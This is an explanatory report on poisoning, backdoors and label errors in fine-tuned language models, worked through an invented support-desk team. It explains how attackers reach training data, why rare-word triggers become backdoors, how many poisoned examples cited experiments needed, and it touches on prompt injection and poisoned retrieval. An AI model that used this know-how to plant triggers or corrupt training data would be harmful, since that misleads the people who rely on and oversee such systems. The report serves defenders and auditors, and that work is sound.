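# Poisoned data, backdoor triggers and mislabelled examples: the risk to a small team's AI system

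## How bad training data reaches a small team's model

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model does. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so wrong examples produce wrong behaviour, whether somebody planned them or clicked the wrong category by mistake. Researchers have studied data poisoning since the mid-2000s, first in spam filters and network security, and later in image recognition and language models.

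Small teams seldom train a model from scratch. They download one, train it further on a few thousand examples from wherever they can get them, and put it to use. Gathering and labelling data is slow and expensive. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note that many organisations and individuals cannot afford to do this themselves, so they take data from outside sources they have no reason to trust.

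### Learning from labelled examples

A labelled example pairs an input, such as the text of a support ticket, with the answer the model should give, such as the label "urgent". The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the model produces an answer for each example, a loss function measures how far that answer is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The algorithm repeats this many thousands of times without checking whether the labels are correct.

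An old spam filter makes the dependence easy to see, because its parameters are little more than word counts. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied a filter called SpamBayes, which gives each word $w$ a raw spam score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of the legitimate messages that do. Suppose the training set has 1,000 messages of each kind, with "invoice" in 10 spam messages and 90 legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.10, which counts as good evidence that a message is legitimate. A stranger then sends 100 junk messages that all contain "invoice", and the user correctly files them as spam. The score rises to 0.53, so the word no longer counts in a message's favour, and the filter is worse than before even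 though every label is correct.

A modern language model depends on its examples in the same way, but it has billions of parameters, and nobody can see the damage by inspecting them.

### Base models and fine-tuning

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes foundation models as large neural networks that developers pre-train on massive, varied datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. A model whose developer publishes its parameters for download is called an open-weight model, and a team can download it as a base model to build on.

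Fine-tuning continues the training from those parameters, on a smaller and more specific dataset. A team can update every parameter or, with less computation, leave the original ones alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both as fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model therefore reflects both the publisher's training and the team's own examples. Odd behaviour can also appear after fine-tuning without an attack. In tests by Li and colleagues, purely benign fine-tuning examples could weaken a model's safety training.

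The running example is an invented team of three people who fine-tune an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to sort and answer incoming support tickets. The label on a training example is either a category, for sorting, or the reply the model should give, for answering. The team has 10,000 training examples: 4,000 from their own past tickets, 3,000 from a public dataset, 2,000 labelled by contractors, and 1,000 from user feedback on earlier answers. One per cent of the training set is therefore 100 examples.

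### Who can change what

| Source | Examples | Who could alter it | Access that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own tickets | 4,000 | Customers write the text; staff record the labels | An email address for the text, a helpdesk login for the labels |
| Public dataset | 3,000 | Contributors, the maintainer, owners of any web pages it links to | A contributor's or maintainer's account, or control of a linked page |
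| Contractors | 2,000 | The labellers and the firm that manages them | The job itself |
| User feedback | 1,000 | Anyone who uses the product | One user account, or several |
| Base model | none | The publisher, anyone who uploads an altered copy, authors of text in its pre-training data | Control of the weights or of the download page; for pre-training data, a page that the publisher collects |
| Machine-written examples | none so far | The operator of the generating model, anyone who supplies text to it | Control of that model or of its input |

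An attacker can control the text of a training example without controlling its label. A stranger who emails the support desk chooses every word of the ticket, but a staff member picks the category. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a similar case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where attackers can submit files to a shared malware service but antivirus tools supply the labels. Poisoning data without control of the labels is called a clean-label attack, and the "invoice" example was one. Every label in such an attack looks correct to a human reviewer. Outsiders therefore supply part of the team's own ticket data, even though it feels like the safest part of the training data.

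A team that uses a public dataset depends on the practices of whoever assembled it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and replace the content. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, concludes that any large dataset may contain adversarial content. That conclusion applies less clearly to a set of three thousand support tickets. If a dataset arrives as one file, it has no links to hijack, and the security of the maintainer's account matters more.

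Much of the research assumes an attacker with the kind of access a contractor has. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker is an outside data provider who contributes a small fraction of the fine-tuning data but has no control over the model's design, the training process or the inputs the model later receives. Li and colleagues report that the most common assumption in the literature they review is that attackers can add bad examples but can't directly change the model's parameters. The invented team is more exposed than that because a single contracting firm handles a fifth of its data.

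User feedback is the smallest source and probably the easiest to abuse. People's reactions to the model become training examples for the next version. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) listed classifiers retrained on data from their own operation among the natural targets of poisoning. An attacker needs 100 accepted pieces of feedback to reach 1% of the team's training set. If nobody limits how much one person can submit, that would take an afternoon with a few accounts.

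An attacker who controls the base model's weights doesn't need access to the team's training examples. According to NIST, attackers can offer malicious models for download, and researchers have made backdoors that survive a later user's fine-tuning. Adapters carry the same risk. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes one on a sharing platform and waits for people to merge it into their models. A team that uses a hosted training service must also trust its operator, who runs the code that sets the model's parameters.

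Machine-written examples are easy to overlook because they can enter the training data without anyone flagging them. The three people may ask a larger model for extra practice tickets, or a contractor may paste the work into a chatbot. Either way, the generating model's mistakes become labels, and unlike one person's slips, they tend to repeat. Anyone who can influence that model, or the text it works from, can therefore indirectly influence the team's data.

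### Four cases, by intent and effect

Labellers can mislabel examples by accident. A contractor might label "the site is down again, whenever you get a chance" as routine because the customer was polite. These errors may be random or follow a pattern, for example when one labeller misunderstands what "urgent" means. A consistent misunderstanding can distort a category just as an attack would. NIST's taxonomy excludes accidental errors, and most of what is known about them comes from people who audit datasets.

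An attacker can poison training data to lower a model's overall accuracy. The simplest way is to flip labels, though NIST notes that this may require changing a large percentage of the training set. The damage also tends to appear in the usual performance figures. If a departing employee swapped a thousand category labels, the team would likely notice a drop in test accuracy before release, even if nobody could explain it.

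Targeted poisoning changes how a model handles particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues imagined a company that wants a customer's filter to send a rival's bid to spam. In their experiment, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in a chosen email changed the filter's classification of it 60% of the time, using 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. They tested only 20 target emails, so the 60% figure is a rough estimate. On a support desk, the equivalent would be a model that handles everything normally except complaints about one product, which it marks as low priority.

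In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples pair a trigger, such as a word, phrase, topic or writing style, with the attacker's chosen answer, and the trained model gives that answer when the trigger appears. Unlike a targeted attack, which fixes the affected inputs in advance, a backdoor lets the attacker pick any input later and add the trigger to it. NIST says that, of the attacks in its taxonomy for predictive models, only backdoors require control over both the training data and the data that the model later receives. Control over the later data is hard to get in many systems but easy at a support desk, because anybody may send a ticket.

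### Two measures, on ten tickets

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts label flipping, which degrades a model's overall performance, with backdoors, which preserve its accuracy on clean inputs.

Suppose the invented team's model has a backdoor that sends urgent tickets to the "routine" queue. The team holds ten urgent tickets that played no part in training. Without the trigger, the model labels nine of them "urgent" and one "routine", so its clean accuracy is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Now somebody who knows the trigger adds it to all ten. The model labels eight of them "routine". The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, is 80%. (The model would have sent one ticket to "routine" anyway, so the fair comparison is with 10% and not with zero.)

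An ordinary test set measures only the model's 90% accuracy, and a model with no backdoor could score the same. To measure the attack success rate, the team would need to know the trigger, which the attacker has no reason to share. Researchers can report this rate because they planted the triggers themselves.

A backdoor can slightly raise a model's measured accuracy, because small teams usually take their test set from the same data as their training set. Suppose 50 of 10,000 examples carry the trigger (a poison rate of 0.5%) and the team sets aside 1,000 at random for testing. About five of the 50 will end up in the test set with the attacker's label, "routine". When the model answers "routine" on those five, the scoring script marks it correct.

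### Attacks that leave the parameters alone

An attacker can also make the system give bad answers without altering its training data. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads while in use, such as a ticket containing an instruction to promise a refund. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. It places these attacks at the deployment stage, after training.

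Planting false documents works at the same stage. Many support assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches an index of help articles and adds the best matches to the model's input, so anyone who can edit the articles can change the answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per target question. That survey classes the attack as data poisoning, but Li and colleagues exclude prompt-based and retrieval-based attacks from their subject because neither updates any parameters. Their distinction is more useful to a defender because it separates attacks that need different fixes. Once the team deletes a false article from the index, the model no longer receives it, but if the model has already learned from a poisoned training example, the team has to retrain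 or repair the model because deleting the example has no effect on it.

Prompt injection and data poisoning stay separate only until the next round of fine-tuning. If the team saves a ticket containing injected instructions along with the model's reply, the pair could become a training example.

### Origins

Nelson and colleagues observed that most attacks on spam filters in the early 2000s changed the message rather than the filter. Cinà and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, in computer security. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages, about 100 in 10,000, could make the SpamBayes filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were very long, however, and at 2% of the training set they contained over six times as much text as the original mailbox. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*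 (2012), by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, targeted classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary fixed by the examples nearest to it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a single poisoned example raised the error rate on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker knew the entire training set, which Biggio and colleagues called a generally unrealistic assumption. Backdoors arrived in 2017 with BadNets, an attack that taught image classifiers to misread any picture with a small patch added to it.

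## Mislabelled data: audits of real datasets and experiments with wrong labels

In a label audit, people recheck the examples in a finished dataset and count the labels they disagree with, which shows how often honest labelling goes wrong. Most audits use public benchmarks, the fixed test sets that researchers use to compare models.

### Error rates in public datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten popular image, text and audio datasets. A program picked out suspicious labels, and five paid online workers checked each one, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the suspicious labels were wrong by this test, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. Handwritten digits had the lowest rate,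 0.15%, and quick sketches the highest, about 10%. Among the text datasets, the rate was 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon reviews. Northcutt and colleagues expect many datasets practitioners collect for their own use to have higher error rates.

The 3.3% is a minimum because the workers saw only what the program had flagged. Experts later checked a sample of unflagged pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and rejected 16% of the labels. That raised the estimated share of wrong labels among ImageNet's 50,000 test images from 6% to nearly 20%. But more than half of the rejected labels in that sample belonged to pictures that showed two categories, so those labels were incomplete rather than false. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images,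 and accepted an old label if it matched any object the annotators marked. By that rule, about 12% of the labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that they agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images.

An audit of scanned office documents comes closer to a support desk's problem. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against written criteria. They found errors in 10.5% of the labels, including 31% of those for letters but only 1.5% of those for résumés. Of the "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. The original release didn't define its categories, so nobody had settled how to tell a letter from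 a memo. An earlier estimate of the error rate, based on 1,000 pages per category, was less than one percentage point below the full count, which is encouraging for a team that can check only a sample.

Error rates are much higher when the label is a long answer rather than a category. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) had SQL experts review the reference answers in two tests of turning questions into database queries. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reviewed 375 translations of English into formal logic. *HLE-Verified* (2026) covers Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions.

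| Audit | Dataset | Labels found wrong | Effect on measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Ten test sets | At least 3.3% on average | Ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged |
| Volkov and colleagues | ImageNet test images | About 12% | Up to 1.2 points higher for classifiers trained on ImageNet, 5 to 6 for general models that read images |
| Larson and Leach | RVL-CDIP | 10.5% | A simple linear model rises from fifth to second |
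| *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | Two database-query tests | 52.8% and 62.8% | 16 systems move by up to nine places |
| *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* | Two logic-translation samples | About 42% in each | Accuracy 11 to 23 points higher |
| *HLE-Verified* | Humanity's Last Exam | 1,143 questions revised, 689 still uncertain | Average accuracy 7 to 10 points higher |

The invented team's category labels are most like the office documents, and its written replies are more like the database queries. At RVL-CDIP's error rate, the team's 10,000 training examples would include about 1,050 wrong labels, while an attacker with a 1% poison rate would add only 100 poisoned examples.

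### Labels written by language models

A larger language model can label tickets cheaply, and its overall error rate may be no higher than a contractor's. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini labelled another model's answers to maths problems as correct or incorrect. People then judged test samples from three datasets and agreed with 90.9% to 94.8% of its labels.

The pattern of the errors is more worrying. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes biases in machine-written labels that keep the same direction across datasets and prompts. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists some known problems: language models tend to favour longer answers and options near the start of a list, and they have more trouble as the number of categories grows. Running the labelling twice won't remove biases like these. If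 "billing" comes first in the team's list of categories, the model could put hundreds of doubtful tickets there.

Wrong labels also distort the team's measurements, most of all when a category is rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulates a medical classifier that is right on 95% of positive cases and 95% of negative ones, tested against labels from a language model that is 90% to 100% accurate. If the same classifier accuracy and the lowest label accuracy applied to 1,000 test tickets, 10% of them urgent, the language model would label 90 of the 100 urgent tickets as urgent, along with 90 of the 900 routine ones. Half of its 180 "urgent" labels would be wrong. If the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to the language model's, it would mark about 90 of those 180 tickets as urgent. The team would conclude that the classifier misses half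 of all urgent tickets, when it really misses 5%.

### Why random errors do less harm than systematic ones

Let $p$ be the true probability that a ticket is urgent, given its text. Let $r_0$ be the chance that a labeller records a routine ticket as urgent, and $r_1$ the chance that a labeller records an urgent ticket as routine. A ticket gets the label "urgent" either because it is urgent and the labeller was right, or because it is routine and the labeller was wrong:

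$$P(\text{recorded urgent}) = (1 - r_1)\,p + r_0\,(1 - p) = (1 - r_0 - r_1)\,p + r_0$$

A model that fits its training labels well learns this recorded probability rather than the true one, because it is trained only on the recorded labels. It classifies a ticket as urgent when the recorded probability is above 0.5.

If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are both 0.2, the recorded probability is $0.6p + 0.2$, which is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is. The model therefore makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

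Now suppose labellers never record a routine ticket as urgent but miss 30% of the urgent ones, so $r_0 = 0$ and $r_1 = 0.3$. The recorded probability is $0.7p$, and the model classifies a ticket as urgent only when $p$ is above $0.5 / 0.7$, or 0.714. A ticket with a 65% chance of being urgent gets a score of 0.455 and goes to the routine queue. If the team knew $r_1$, it could correct for the missed labels by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35.

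The same number of wrong labels can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Suppose 2,000 of the team's 10,000 tickets are urgent, half of the urgent ones are politely worded, and 600 labels are wrong.

| Where the 600 errors fall | $r_0$ | $r_1$ | The model calls a ticket urgent when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 0.06 | 0.06 | $p > 0.5$, as with correct labels |
| On urgent tickets, at random | 0 | 0.3 | $p > 0.714$ |
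| On polite urgent tickets only | 0 | 0.6 if polite, 0 if not | Never, if the ticket is polite |

When the errors are on polite tickets, the recorded probability for a polite ticket can't rise above 0.4, even if the ticket is certainly urgent. Half of all urgent tickets end up in the wrong queue. A single cut-off can't fix this, because the right cut-off is 0.5 for blunt tickets and 0.2 for polite ones.

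The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true category, which is false for the polite tickets unless the team treats them as a separate group. Northcutt and colleagues call the assumption reasonable, noting that people are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. It is less reasonable for tickets, where tone and length can mislead a labeller. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (2022) gives other causes of wrong labels that have little to do with chance, such as an annotator who marks every line as a greeting, or a list of categories that lacks the right one.

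Random errors also increase the amount of data the team needs. With $r_0 = r_1 = 0.2$, the differences between recorded probabilities shrink to 0.6 of their true size, so the team needs about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many examples to estimate a borderline probability equally well. The effect of random errors also depends on the training method. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that support vector machines, the boundary-drawing classifiers that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2012, are not robust to uniformly random label errors.

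Asking several people to label each ticket reduces random mistakes. If three labellers each wrongly mark 10% of tickets as urgent or routine, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three think a polite ticket can't be urgent, the vote is wrong on every polite ticket that is urgent. Volkov and colleagues make the same point about crowdsourced image labels, and note that on fine-grained categories one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

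### Experiments with flipped labels

In label flipping, an attacker changes the labels but not the examples. *BadLabel* (2023) traces the idea to 2010, when researchers labelled legitimate emails "spam". For years afterwards, most experiments used simple two-category classifiers. *BadLabel* extended the attack to deep neural networks with many categories.

Simple classifiers can lose little accuracy even when many training labels are wrong. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the training labels in two image datasets. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of a linear support vector machine fell from 84.0% to 81.3% with 5% of labels flipped and to 79.1% with 20%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. Dealing with accidental labelling errors brings gains of a similar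 size. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), automatic handling of mislabelled text examples improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%.

An attacker who chooses carefully which labels to flip does more damage than one who flips the same number at random. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) compared random flips with several attacks that compute which labels to flip, using the same share of flipped labels for each. The computed attacks caused higher error rates on most of the real datasets. One of them pushed the test error to almost 50% on two datasets, about the same as random guessing between two equally common categories. Two crude rules, which pick examples by their distance from the boundary between categories, did less damage than the computed attacks. Flips far from the boundary had little effect on classifiers with curved boundaries, probably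 because the boundary can bend around an isolated wrong label without changing the classifier's other answers.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip usually needs to know more than one who flips them at random. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) says that random flipping requires access only to the training data, while an early method of choosing flips also requires access to the model and the training procedure. But *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites a 2017 attack that worked on linear models whose details the attacker couldn't see.

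A dishonest contractor at the invented support desk wouldn't have the model and would hardly need it. They could record every complaint about one product as routine, without computing which labels to flip, and do the same kind of damage as the polite tickets in the table above. The experiments with computed flips show how bad the worst case can be for simple classifiers, but a team that hires labellers is more likely to face someone who flips labels by topic.

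### Confident learning, worked on eight tickets

Northcutt and colleagues picked out the suspicious labels with a method called confident learning. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the method, which estimates how often labellers record each category as each of the others. It requires only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, and a free software package runs it.

The team first needs out-of-sample predictions, where the prediction for each ticket comes from a model that didn't train on that ticket. Otherwise the model might repeat a wrong label it had memorised. The usual approach is to split the data into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and rotate until every ticket has a prediction. Suppose this gives the following results for eight tickets.

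| Ticket | Recorded label | Predicted urgent | Predicted routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can log in | urgent | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2. Checkout page is down | urgent | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3. Reports load slowly today | urgent | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4. How do I change my logo? | urgent | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5. Please resend last month's invoice | routine | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6. Can I add a second user? | routine | 0.10 | 0.90 |
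| 7. Typo on the pricing page | routine | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8. Site is down again, whenever you get a chance | routine | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The next step sets a threshold for each category, equal to the model's average confidence in that category across the tickets labelled with it. For "urgent" this is the average of 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.20, which is 0.60. For "routine" it is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.35, which is 0.75. The model is less confident on tickets labelled "urgent", so a lower probability counts as confident for that category.

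The method then compares each ticket with both thresholds and counts it under the category whose threshold it reaches (or the more probable one, if it reaches both). Ticket 4 has 0.80 for "routine", which is above 0.75, so it counts as recorded urgent but probably routine. Ticket 8 has 0.65 for "urgent", which is above 0.60, so it counts as recorded routine but probably urgent. Ticket 3 reaches neither threshold and drops out, although a simple check for disagreement would have flagged it. The result is the count matrix:

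| | Probably urgent | Probably routine |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded urgent | 2 | 1 |
| Recorded routine | 1 | 3 |

The method then scales each row up to the total number of tickets with that label. The first row covers three of the four tickets with its label, so its one suspected error becomes 1.33. Adding the one in the second row gives 2.33 suspected errors in eight tickets, or 29%. Northcutt and colleagues score each ticket by subtracting the highest probability for any other category from the probability of the recorded label, and flag the lowest scores. Ticket 4 scores −0.60, ticket 8 scores −0.30 and ticket 3 scores −0.20, so the method flags tickets 4 and 8. A person then reads both and decides whether their labels are wrong.

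The method misses **consistent errors**. If a contractor had recorded every polite outage report as routine, the model would have learned that rule and given ticket 8 a high probability of being routine, so the method would have left it off the list. Larson and Leach measured the effect on RVL-CDIP's test pages, where their own review found 11.8% of the labels wrong or uncertain. They ran confident learning with eleven models. It estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong and flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the review had rejected, with the fewest flagged when it used the most accurate model.

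Detectors look better than this in tests with artificial errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a different score, also computed from a trained model, on small images. It measured the chance that the score ranks a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one. With random errors, that chance was about 0.99 on both datasets that allow a comparison. With errors people had made, it was 0.96 to 0.97 on the dataset with 10 categories and 0.91 on the one with 100.

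Rare categories cause false alarms. Suppose the team has only five tickets about legal threats. Because the model trained on so few, it gives them an average probability of 0.20 for "legal", and that average becomes the category's threshold. If the billing threshold is 0.80, an ordinary billing complaint with 0.70 for "billing" and 0.25 for "legal" misses the billing threshold but passes the legal one. The matrix then counts it as a mislabelled legal threat.

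A weak model also wastes reviewers' time by flagging more correct labels. On RVL-CDIP, 60% of the pages flagged with AlexNet, an old image classifier, had correct labels, compared with 43% for the strongest model. The share of useful flags varies a lot between datasets. Workers confirmed 82 of 93 flags in the newsgroup posts but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the errors confident learning flags in CIFAR-10 don't match the ones people recognise well.

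The method still works better than chance. An ImageNet picture that it flagged was 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong label as one it didn't flag, and Northcutt and colleagues recommend using it to decide what to check first. A cruder screen works about as well. Guo collected the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and 61% of them had wrong labels, against 11.1% overall. Ranking pictures by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label gave 58% for the same number of pictures. But the crude screen finds only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, so neither approach can show that a dataset is clean.

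### Language models as label checkers

A general language model has not been trained on the team's labels, so it may detect a consistent error that the team's own model has learned. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* compared language models' answers with the recorded labels in existing text datasets and found label error rates of 6% to 21%. The models' accuracy in flagging errors depended heavily on their confidence. When a model's confidence that a label was wrong exceeded 95%, it was right over two-thirds of the time.

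Other results are less encouraging. *Adjudicator* (2025) tested checkers on 1,000 items, half of them mislabelled. A single language model found 38% of the errors, and 66% of its flags were right. It therefore wrongly flagged about a fifth of the correct labels, which would matter more in data with fewer errors. At the same rates, in a set of 10,000 tickets with 5% wrong labels, it would find 190 of the 500 errors and raise about 1,860 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. A group of language-model agents that could also consult a structured map of the categories found 98% of the errors with almost no false alarms. However, somebody has to build that map, and the test had only 15 errors between closely related categories, of which the agents found three.

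Tests on images also show that models used to check labels miss errors and flag correct labels as wrong. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators on a set of difficult pictures, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to theirs in about half of cases. Guo used two models to check ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures chosen because a classifier had failed on them, and reported errors in 4% of the pictures. A human annotator who could not see the labels found errors in 10%.

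A checker is more useful for choosing which labels people review than for changing labels itself. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* used a language model to direct human reviewers to the translations most likely to be wrong, and reports that this greatly reduced review effort with no loss of quality. The checker should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the labels, which would probably repeat its own mistakes.

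Frequent disagreements between the same two categories may be a sign of bad instructions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, used language models' labelling errors to find unclear or conflicting rules in two published codebooks, the written guides that annotators follow. After they rewrote those rules, the targeted errors became less common on new examples. Some rewrites helped both language models they tested, while others helped only one. The team could clarify its own rules in an afternoon, for example by writing down whether a polite report of an outage is urgent.

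### How errors in the test set hide errors in training

A labelling habit that affects the training data also affects a test set taken from the same data. Suppose the team tests on 1,000 tickets, and 60 of them are polite outage reports that the contractor recorded as routine. The current model has learned the same habit and answers "routine" on all 60. It is right on 900 of the other 940, so its measured accuracy is 96%, but its true accuracy is 90%. A second model that gets the same 900 right but answers "urgent" on the 60 has a measured accuracy of 90% and a true accuracy of 96%, so if the team chooses by measured accuracy, it will release the worse model.

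Something close to this happened with RVL-CDIP. LayoutLMv3, one of the two most accurate models on the original test labels, predicted the original wrong label for 76% of the test pages that Larson and Leach moved to another category, and the corrected label for 16%. When they corrected the test labels, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.6%, while most of the weaker models improved. Retraining on corrected labels raised its accuracy to 97.5%.

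Northcutt and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the ImageNet pictures whose labels they could correct. The model that ranked first of 34 on their original labels fell to 29th on the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn systematic labelling errors more fully. Those pictures made up only 2.9% of the test set used for this comparison, so the overall ranking hardly moved. If the share rose to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on correct labels.

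Near-copies in the training set can also inflate the test score. Larson and Leach found that 35% of RVL-CDIP's test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, often the same form with different entries. Models retrained on corrected labels still scored 0.9 to 3.1 points lower when the test left out pages with copies in the training set. Support tickets have the same problem, because customers send automatic error reports and reply to templates.

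Larson and Leach also tested the same models on 1,002 pages from other sources, in the same categories. LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% after training on the original labels and 97.2% after training on the corrected ones. That is a gain of more than 13 points, compared with fewer than three on the original test set. Nearly all of the gain came from handwritten pages. Models that read only the text gained between 1.1 and 5.1 points, and a support desk is closer to that case. To measure any of these gains, the team would need a test set that it had checked by hand, because labels from the contractor who made the errors wouldn't be reliable enough.

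## Backdoor experiments: how a trigger is planted and how many examples it takes

Hand-checked test labels would expose the contractor's habit but not a backdoor. To study backdoors, researchers add a chosen number of poisoned examples to their own models' training data and count how often the trigger works. These experiments show what the poisoned examples do once they are there, but not how hard it is to get them in.

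### Why training produces a backdoor

Suppose 50 tickets in the training set report outages, are labelled "routine", and all contain the same odd word. The model could fit those labels by giving less weight to outages in general, but then it would get hundreds of genuine outage reports wrong. It could also treat the odd word as a sign that a ticket is routine, which would cause no errors on other tickets because none of them contain the word. Training reduces the total error, so the model tends to learn the link between the odd word and the "routine" label.

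A very simple model makes this exact. It gives each ticket a content score $c$, which is high if the text sounds urgent, and adds a weight $w$ if the odd word is present:

$$P(\text{urgent}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + wt)}}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the ticket contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ starts at zero. The loss on a ticket is $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave the recorded label. The model gives an outage report with $c = 3$ a 95% probability of being urgent, so the label "routine" produces a loss of 3.05, and 50 such tickets produce a total loss of 152. If $w$ falls to −6, the total loss on those 50 drops to 2.4, and the loss on the other 9,950 tickets stays the same.

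Each time the model trains on a ticket, $w$ changes by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(P - y)\,t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and $y$ is 1 if the recorded label is "urgent" and 0 if it is "routine". A clean ticket has $t = 0$ and leaves $w$ alone, however many clean tickets there are. Fifty poisoned tickets therefore push $w$ equally far in one pass through 1,000 tickets or through 100,000. In this model, the poison count matters and the poison rate doesn't.

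A real language model has no separate parameter for the trigger word. Training on clean examples changes parameters that the backdoor also uses, so it may weaken the backdoor, but only experiments can show by how much.

Clean tickets weaken the link directly if they contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger were an ordinary word that also appeared in 150 correctly labelled outage reports. Those tickets would push $w$ back up. Of the 200 outage reports with the word, 75% would now be labelled "urgent", so a model that fits its labels would still predict "urgent". A trigger works best when it is rare in the clean data, and a trigger that is rare in one dataset may be common in another.

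### From image patches to words

BadNets, the 2017 attack on image classifiers, fits this account. Ordinary photographs don't contain the attacker's patch, so no correctly labelled picture weakens the link between the patch and the wrong answer. The equivalent in text is a rare word. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* tested that version as a baseline, alongside newer triggers, on four language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers poisoned about 1% of each of three training sets: 55 examples for sorting questions by type, 810 for sorting news stories by topic, and 364 for following written instructions. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the four models.

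| Trigger | Sorting questions (55 poisoned) | Sorting news (810) | Following instructions (364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word, as in BadNets | 98–100% | 59–98% | 0–1% |
| Two words that must appear together | 82–99% | 56–98% | 86–92% |
| A fixed sentence structure | 93–98% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| An emotional writing style | 100% | 98–100% | 99–100% |

The rare word worked almost every time with 55 poisoned examples, less reliably with 810, and hardly ever when the model had to write a whole sentence chosen by the attacker. The number of poisoned examples in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another with a different task or trigger. Other triggers worked well on written replies, so the rare word's poor result there doesn't mean such replies are safe.

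Most of the poisoned sorting models kept their clean accuracy, but one of the four did not. Its accuracy on the news stories was 95.3% after clean fine-tuning and about 90% after poisoning with either the rare word or the emotional style. A team would notice this five-point drop only if it had a clean version of the model for comparison.

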